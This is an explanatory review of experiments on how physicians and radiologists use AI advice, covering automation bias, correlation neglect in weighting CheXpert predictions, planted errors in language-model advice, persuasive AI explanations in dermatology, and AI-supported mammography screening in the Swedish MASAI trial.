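There is less evidence about whether clinicians correct bias than there is that bias exists. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with both actors reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

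Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians assessing the white man and from 63% to 80% among those assessing the Black woman, so the gap between the two groups barely changed, from 16 points to 15. The advice added no bias, which is reassuring, but it was sound and did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so physicians had no biased output to correct.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) did give physicians a false classification to correct. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels meant nothing, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The doctors saw each result immediately.

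They treated 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50.

The doctors' treatment choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover and about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because fewer "low" patients got the drug. A doctor who noticed only how many people recovered would think the label was right. To find the error, she had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors still generally trusted the labels and failed to notice that it didn't work.

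The labels had nothing to do with race, and real doctors know far more about a patient than one label. But the care-management programme could mislead doctors in much the same way. If Ruth never gets a nurse, her doctor won't find out how much a nurse would have helped.

In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62% were concerned that AI would replicate human biases. General concern may make little difference, since doctors' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on whom they treated in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues. More specific warnings look more promising. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduced how much of an AI system's bias people absorbed in a simulated diagnosis task. However, that task used invented diseases and tissue samples, and if Ruth's doctor were warned that a score is sometimes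 wrong, the doctor still wouldn't know that it was wrong in her case.

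## Radiologists given AI predictions and patient histories

A doctor who knows that a score can be wrong still has to decide how much weight to give it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 radiologists made that decision. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's prediction, and each time they stated how likely an abnormality was. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave the AI and whether they counted the same evidence twice.

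### The four conditions

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. In the four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

The patient history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This was local knowledge, because the AI had only the image. For example, a white patch on a lung might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a cough for weeks, pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation. Without that cough, cancer becomes more likely.

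The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several findings. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 X-rays alongside its predictions. They also had to pass a short quiz that checked whether they knew the AI had not seen the patient histories.

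Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so each one worked in several conditions. Most of them (159) read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases in each of the four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

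The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Doctors have no definitive test for checking readings of many such findings, so five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York read every case with its history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the five radiologists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

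### Histories helped slightly and predictions did not

By the panel's standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. Using a statistical formula to combine the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading raised the AUROC to 0.88.

Each radiologist's error was the gap between the probability they stated and the panel's verdict. A radiologist who gives 30% to a finding that the panel judged absent is 30 points off. With the X-ray alone, the average gap was 22.6 points. Adding a patient history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4%, which is statistically significant but small. Adding the AI's prediction increased the average gap by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Giving radiologists both had no detectable extra benefit.

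Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to it, and they spent about 4% longer on each patient. Some could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference.

On average, the gains and losses from the prediction roughly cancelled out. The prediction helped when it was close to zero, meaning the finding was very probably absent, and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

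The losses need explaining, because more evidence can't make a person who uses it correctly do worse on average. At worst, she would ignore a prediction that added nothing to what she already knew.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a model estimates a patient's chance of a disease at 20%, and his doctor knows a fact with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it.

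If the fact is new to the model, the doctor should raise her estimate to 50%. Among 100 patients with a score of 20%, 20 have the disease. The fact might be true of 16 of those 20 and of 16 of the other 80, so half of the 32 patients it applies to have the disease. The calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4 makes them 4 to 4, or 50%.

If the model has already used the fact, the right answer is still 20%. A doctor who multiplies the odds by 4 anyway counts the fact twice and gets 50%, which is far too high.

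Many real cases fall between the two. The fact might be a faint shadow that the model partly picked up. Among patients with the same score, the shadow might then be only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, and the right answer would be about 27%.

This mistake is called correlation neglect. Clinicians also make it when they treat a sepsis alert as independent confirmation even though their own antibiotic order helped trigger it. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologist's information overlapped heavily with the AI's because both used the same image.

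When the AI and the radiologist rely on some of the same information, a prediction above the usual rate can be a reason for the radiologist to lower his estimate. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist sees a faint patch and puts the chance at 40%, then learns that the AI's prediction is 30%. If the AI usually gives about 60% when he sees a patch like this one, a prediction of 30% is a reason to lower his estimate. If he ignores the overlap, he raises it instead, because 30% is twice the usual rate.

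The radiologists seem to have made this mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, those who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, but the researchers estimated that they should have given lower ones.

### Inferring the weights from stated probabilities

To tell double counting apart from simple distrust of the AI, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologist's answers about the same case with and without the prediction. The two groups who saw their patients more than once supplied 11,420 such pairs. The researchers described each pair with this formula:

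ln(odds with AI) = b × ln(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × ln(odds without AI)

Here b is the weight on the AI's prediction and d is the weight on the radiologist's own view. A radiologist who used the evidence perfectly would give both a weight of 1 and use a likelihood ratio that allowed for what she had already seen in the X-ray.

Nobody can observe that ratio directly, so the researchers estimated it by training a model to predict the panel's verdict from both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided answers. This shows how much the AI's prediction adds once the radiologist's view is known. They then checked whether the radiologists' answers fitted this ratio or a simpler one that treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence.

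The simpler ratio fitted much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists were therefore double counting, and they also gave the AI much less weight than their own view. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that would multiply the odds by 10 at full weight multiplies them by only 1.8. The radiologist with the faint patch would move slightly in the wrong direction, from 40% to about 47%.

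Double counting can explain why the AI's predictions did harm. Underweighting alone can't, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still makes decisions at least as good as before. Double counting also implies where the harm should occur. Seeing the AI's prediction widened the gap by 4.2 points in the 22.5% of readings where double counting should push radiologists the wrong way, and narrowed it by 9.5 points in the 25% where double counting should still leave them better off.

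The evidence for underweighting is weaker, because it depends on taking the stated percentages literally. A radiologist might say 40% about findings that the panel confirms only 20% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues converted the radiologists' unaided answers into the rates at which the panel agreed, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view. Double counting still fitted the data better than the alternatives.

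Other work supports both findings to some extent. The November 2025 revision of an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), used a different machine-learning method to estimate the correct answers and reached the same conclusions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment with AI advice, also found that people gave the AI too little weight even though it was often more accurate than they were. Its estimates suggest that people who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more weight.

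Skitka's students had the opposite problem and made obvious mistakes by following their automated aid. The radiologists had no joystick task to distract them, and they had to give a number, which probably encouraged them to consider their own view first.

If radiologists are making both errors, telling them to trust the AI more could backfire. It would help where they already adjust in the right direction but do more damage where they adjust in the wrong one. They would also need to learn what the AI usually predicts when they see a given pattern themselves.

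### Sending each case to the AI or to a radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Researchers use the term deferral for a rule that sends each case to either a model or a person. This version adds the radiologist with AI as a third option and picks the option with the lowest total cost, counting $10 for a radiologist's time plus the expected cost of mistakes. It treats a false alarm as half as costly as a missed finding, in line with the radiologists' own decisions about which patients needed follow-up.

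Whether a radiologist is worth paying depends on the cost of a missed finding. If a missed finding costs $100, she must prevent the equivalent of one missed finding in every ten cases, but if it costs $10,000, one in every thousand is enough.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case when a missed finding costs less than $100. Even when the cost is very high, radiologists should read only about 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. When the prediction was near zero, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who had seen it. Radiologists did better without seeing the prediction when it was in the middle of the range.

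The most accurate version of this rule would make fewer serious mistakes than a radiologist reading everything unaided, and would save $4.90 per case. These savings depend on each X-ray raising only one question. If the AI rules out an opacity but a radiologist still has to look for a broken rib, the hospital saves little or nothing. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew the AI had already taken the easy cases.

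The conclusion also depends on how these radiologists used the predictions. If they had combined the evidence perfectly, the AI alone would decide 21% of cases when a missed finding cost $10,000, and AI-assisted radiologists would read the rest. Better training could therefore change the recommendation, but the experiment did not test training.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, and the physician Eric Topol made the argument to radiologists in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA (2025)). Approved tools in the United States mostly assist a doctor, the arrangement that did badly in the experiment.

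### A different panel, a different ranking

The results depend on the Mount Sinai panel being a good guide to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, some of them built from the answers of the other radiologists in the experiment. In the last two columns, a minus sign means that the information made radiologists more accurate:

| Reference standard | Radiologists less accurate than the AI | Effect of AI prediction (points) | Effect of history (points) |
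|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai panel | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Mount Sinai panel, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Mount Sinai panel, present if above 30% | 78% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Other participants, with histories | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

Effects smaller than about 0.8 points could easily be chance.

The evidence that histories helped looks weak. The Mount Sinai radiologists who set the standard had read the histories, so participants who also read them would tend to agree with the panel more, whether or not the histories made anyone more accurate. When the standard came from people who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit disappeared. That test is biased against histories, because radiologists could get no credit for what they learned from them. But in the clear cases, the benefit was also too small to distinguish from chance.

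The disappointing result for AI assistance is more robust. Even under the most favourable standard, which used the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the improvement was only 0.6 points.

The AI's ranking changes most. It was slightly worse than a typical radiologist when judged against the other participants. This comparison may make the radiologists look better than they are, because they could share habits that the panel and the AI lack. But if the AI is only average, the case for letting it decide half of the X-rays alone is much weaker.

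### Who benefits from the AI

48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's predictions than without them, so they might reasonably ignore the average result. It would be useful for a hospital to know in advance which radiologists these are.

In 2024, Feiyang Yu and colleagues used data from 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings to look for predictors of how AI affected each radiologist's accuracy. Averaged over all findings, the effect ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point decrease. Unaided errors were between 6 and 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from an 8.9-point increase in error to a 5.6-point decrease.

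Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Unaided accuracy did not reliably predict it either. Measuring accuracy and the AI's effect on the same cases would have made weaker radiologists appear to gain most, because a radiologist who does badly on a few cases by chance will usually do better on a second reading, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another, and the pattern disappeared.

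The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. When it was within 20 points of the right answer, radiologists improved by an average of 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, they got worse by nearly 17 points. Giving the AI little weight on average evidently didn't protect them from its worst mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists gained more from AI predictions if they were better at judging their own accuracy. Until someone confirms this result, a hospital will have to test a radiologist with and without the AI's predictions to know whether she should see them.

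### Newer models and everyday practice

CheXpert gives only a percentage, without marking where the problem is on the image, and was seven years old when the latest version of the paper appeared. A newer model might be more accurate and therefore more useful. But if it also used the patient's history, the radiologist would have less local knowledge to add and more of her evidence would overlap with the model's, so correlation neglect could do more harm. Only a similar experiment with a current model can show which effect is larger.

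The paper leaves open whether its conclusions apply to generative AI. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar said that "the entire conversation changes" once an AI can competently handle the range of tasks a senior trainee doctor does. In July 2025, he thought no system could do this yet.

The setting was artificial too. The radiologists moved sliders instead of writing reports, nobody's treatment depended on their answers, and they didn't find out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right. Their accuracy was similar to that of the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, so they were probably making a normal effort. But the tool was unfamiliar and they used it for only a few hours, so they might use it differently after two years.

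*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines the everyday work of nearly 400 radiologists, covering more than 100,000 scans, while a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning its predictions. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, and the study had no randomly chosen group working without the AI. Radiologists also differed widely here, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all of them.

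Follow-up scans are a partial check on whether the overrides were correct. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed 54% of the time that the follow-up scan showed no clot. Some of those clots may never have existed, while others may have dissolved because the radiologist's override got the patient treated.

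## Physicians given wrong advice by language models

CheXpert gives a radiologist only a percentage, whereas a language model such as ChatGPT writes out a diagnosis, the findings that support it and the tests to order next. That gives a doctor more to check, but a well-written argument for the wrong disease may persuade her more than a number would. Since 2025, several research teams have given doctors AI advice that was sometimes wrong and measured how the doctors' decisions changed.

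### Errors in three cases out of six

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions in 75 minutes. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers. Each case came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The physicians could read it or ignore it, and they could also use conventional reference sources.

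Half of the participants received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in then marked the answers. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

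The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The last column comes from a statistical model, so it differs from a simple subtraction. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 22 physicians. The preprint's 95% confidence interval for the reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

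These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole drop came from the other three, the share of correct first diagnoses in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points, from roughly 90% to 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. If the errors affected only those who did, their accuracy on the same three cases fell by about 41 points. This estimate is rough because a physician who caught one error might have rejected sound advice in the next case and lost marks there.

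Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But after 20 hours of training, some of it on this problem, physicians were still vulnerable to errors they were qualified to spot. Skitka's students also kept following wrong instructions, though fewer of them, after learning about automation bias.

Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 14-point gap does not measure how much harm flawed advice does compared with having no AI. If these physicians would have scored 70% on their own, sound advice raised their score by about 15 points, and even advice that was wrong half the time raised it by about 3. If they would have scored 80%, sound advice raised their score by only 5 points, and the flawed advice lowered it by about 7. The trial's results are consistent with either baseline, and a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot would want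 to know which is right.

### A traffic light made from three other models

One possible remedy is to warn doctors when a particular recommendation looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again put significant errors into the advice for three of them.

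One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The second group's reasoning scores averaged 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real benefit could be very small or about as large as the whole gap in the first trial.

The physicians got both cues together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The case rating probably helped more, because they couldn't use the benchmark figure to tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. A high figure might even have discouraged them from checking.

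The case rating was the average from three language models of different families. Suppose ChatGPT attributes a man's chest pain to acid reflux when he actually has a blood clot in his lung. If the other three models put the accuracy of that advice at 10%, 20% and 30%, the average is 20%, the light turns red, and the physician looks again. (These figures are invented.)

The method depends on the other models not making the same mistake. If each of the three misses a fifth of ChatGPT's errors, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss less than 1% of the errors. If they always miss the same ones, all three will miss a fifth, and the physician will see a green light for each of those errors. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

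Planted errors may make the rating look better than it is. The researchers chose these errors, whereas the errors ChatGPT makes by itself are ones a language model is prone to, so other models are more likely to make them too. A test on ChatGPT's natural errors would be harder and more informative.

The rating would also fail when the written case omits the decisive fact. If nobody has recorded that a feverish patient just returned from a country with malaria, all four models may miss the disease. A doctor who knows about the trip should ignore the green light. Treating it as an independent second opinion would be correlation neglect.

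Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 20% average 70%, although the 20% may reflect a real problem that the other two ratings don't. When ChatGPT correctly names an unusual disease, the other models might give that diagnosis low ratings and lead the physician to override it.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

A doctor who could follow the model's reasoning and judge it might not need a traffic light. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether explanations help doctors do this. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

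In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI's prediction was right for ten of them. The two wrong predictions were mistakes the model had actually made, and the researchers kept the error rate close to the model's real rate.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points:

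| Help given | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right, but they also did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the prediction alone was only just statistically significant.

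This is partly because of how the researchers produced the explanations. One model classified the image, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for that classification, whether or not it was correct. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The justification was that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which is a recognised warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features. More often, they overstated the significance of ambiguous ones, an error that a person without training would struggle to notice.

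In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in each photograph. On their own, they got the first diagnosis right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 points, and wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.

The physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with a written explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference wasn't statistically significant. But the explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

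Orson Xu, the lead author, argues in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The physicians got 11.5% of diagnoses right on their own, so bad advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, while the lay people, who were right about 70% of the time on their own, could lose far more. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis had followed bad advice, but her score stayed the same.

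Xu and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" people among them than among the physicians. They defined a deferential person as someone who was right only when the AI was right. A student who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the cases it missed would also fit that definition. Less skilled people will therefore tend to look more deferential even if the AI hasn't persuaded them of anything.

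The physicians also had less information than they would in a clinic. The photographs came without any patient history, so the physicians had no local knowledge to compare with the AI's prediction. One of the diseases was Lyme disease, which ticks spread, and a doctor with a real patient would ask about tick bites.

### Experts with more accuracy to lose

An earlier experiment had shown that wrong advice can badly impair expert judgement. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

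*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. This makes it less likely that expertise protected Xu's primary care physicians.

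In a 2023 trial with written cases, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not reliably prevent the decline.

Seeing the AI's answer first may make people more likely to follow it. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the prediction from the start and asked others to give their own diagnosis first. Among physicians whose prediction came with a written explanation, the share who counted as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the prediction first. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that it might therefore be better to make users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion. The evidence for this is still thin, because final accuracy was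 about the same in either order in both experiments, and the increase in deference among lay people was not statistically significant.

### Doctors who saw what happened to their patients

In most of these experiments, the doctors never learned whether the advice had been right. In practice they sometimes do, and they might stop trusting a bad system after a few bad outcomes.

Vinas and colleagues tested this hope with 223 physicians in two experiments. In the first, meaningless AI labels led doctors to believe that a drug worked better for some patients than for others. Even after seeing the outcomes of 60 patients, they rated the labels' reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5.

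In the second experiment, 118 of the physicians could give patients a drug that made no difference to their 70% chance of recovery. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive to it and 37% of those labelled less sensitive. They then rated its effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 0.

The doctors saw evidence against the drug, since on average each withheld it from about 25 of the 60 patients and saw about 18 of those recover anyway. But doctors who gave the drug to more patients tended to rate it as more effective, especially for the patients labelled less sensitive. As in the first experiment, their own prescribing made the error harder to notice.

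These labels came without any argument, so persuasive writing can't explain why doctors trusted them. The disease was also invented, so the doctors had no medical knowledge to check the labels against. Vinas and colleagues accept that following a classification system can be sensible in that position, because doctors learn to work within tested protocols and nobody had told these doctors that this one was untested. That is a better excuse for the first few decisions than for the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

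### Advice that helped, and advice that doctors wasted

Other trials have given doctors a language model, with whatever errors it made, and measured the overall effect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared 50 American physicians with and without access to GPT-4, all of whom could use their normal reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

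GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, but the physicians with access to it gained almost nothing. Like the radiologists who saw CheXpert's predictions, they seem to have given good advice too little weight.

A recent experiment suggests that physicians' response to advice depends partly on its source. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to assess written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician then saw either an AI prediction or an equally accurate result from a dipstick, a common urine test. Those who saw the AI prediction changed their estimates 41% less than those who saw the dipstick result.

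Physicians do better on some tasks with a language model. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided on diagnosis, tests and treatment in five cases based on real patients. NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 performed significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. In the chest pain trial by Goh, Bunning and colleagues, sound advice from GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy by 17 or 18 points.

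The trials' results may differ partly because of how the physicians received the advice. In the chest pain trial, they answered first and then saw GPT-4's recommendation, whereas the 50 physicians in the diagnostic trial could use a chatbot as they liked. A doctor who asks the chatbot a narrow question, or never asks about the diagnosis she has overlooked, won't get the answer GPT-4 would have given from the whole case.

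*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, came closer to a real consultation than earlier research by testing a system that makes suggestions while the physician is talking to the patient. It also found signs of over-reliance. The consultations were simulated, and the other language-model trials used written cases or videos, so none of them shows what happens to patients when the doctor has others waiting.

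### How often the advice is wrong

Researchers made half of the recommendations wrong in the trials in Pakistan, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of theirs wrong after the first ten. These figures are not estimates of how often a real system makes mistakes. Researchers plant many errors because most physicians in a six-case trial would never see one if advice were wrong in only one case out of 50.

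Planting errors in the advice also lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case. A model's natural mistakes tend to come in difficult cases, where doctors would do badly without any advice. With planted errors, researchers can give the same case to two groups, one with sound advice and the other with advice containing an error.

To estimate the overall effect of a tool, one needs both the response to errors and their real frequency. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, then

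change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × gain when right − *e* × loss when wrong

Among Xu's lay participants who were given written explanations, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. One prediction in six was wrong in the study, so their overall accuracy rose by 7.7 points. If people had responded in the same way at other error rates, overall accuracy would have risen by nearly 12 points with one prediction in 20 wrong and fallen by about 4 with half wrong. It would have stayed the same with about 39% wrong.

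This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, although missing a melanoma is far worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one. It also assumes that people respond to each error in the same way however rare errors are. But a physician who sees three errors in six cases may well become suspicious, while one who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may have stopped checking. If so, trials with many planted errors could understate how readily doctors follow a rare one.

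Records of older software show that doctors also miss errors that nobody planted. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they didn't need.

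## Cancer screening: AI that allocates human readers, and skill loss

A language model gives a doctor an answer to accept or reject, whereas AI in breast cancer screening can decide how much human attention each scan gets. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists who worked this way found more cancers with far fewer readings. This still depends on people who can spot what the AI misses, and a study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that doctors who regularly use AI may get worse at that.

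### Two readers for every scan

Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Fewer than one in 100 has cancer, and the signs can be faint. European guidelines therefore recommend double reading, in which two radiologists look at every scan, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. The two radiologists read the images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

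Even when two readers check each scan, they miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that the German programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016. Many of the rest become interval cancers, which are found after a normal scan and before the next one is due. Double reading also takes a lot of time in countries that are short of radiologists, and most of that time is spent on scans of healthy women.

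### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), run by Lund University, tested whether one human reader is enough for most scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

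In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas on the scans, but radiologists made every decision about whom to recall.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women and 100 of them score 10. Double reading takes 2,000 readings. With the AI, 900 women need one reading each and 100 need two, for a total of 1,100, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44.2%. Reading time probably fell by less, because most of the eliminated readings were of easy scans. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag.

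The cancer counts below come from Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026), the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues:

| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
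| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, 53 of them invasive, meaning they had spread into the surrounding breast tissue. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. AI support did not lead to many more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group, but the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

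The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, because that rate would rise if a program often left cancers to a single reader who missed them. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly met the non-inferiority standard. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline and the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

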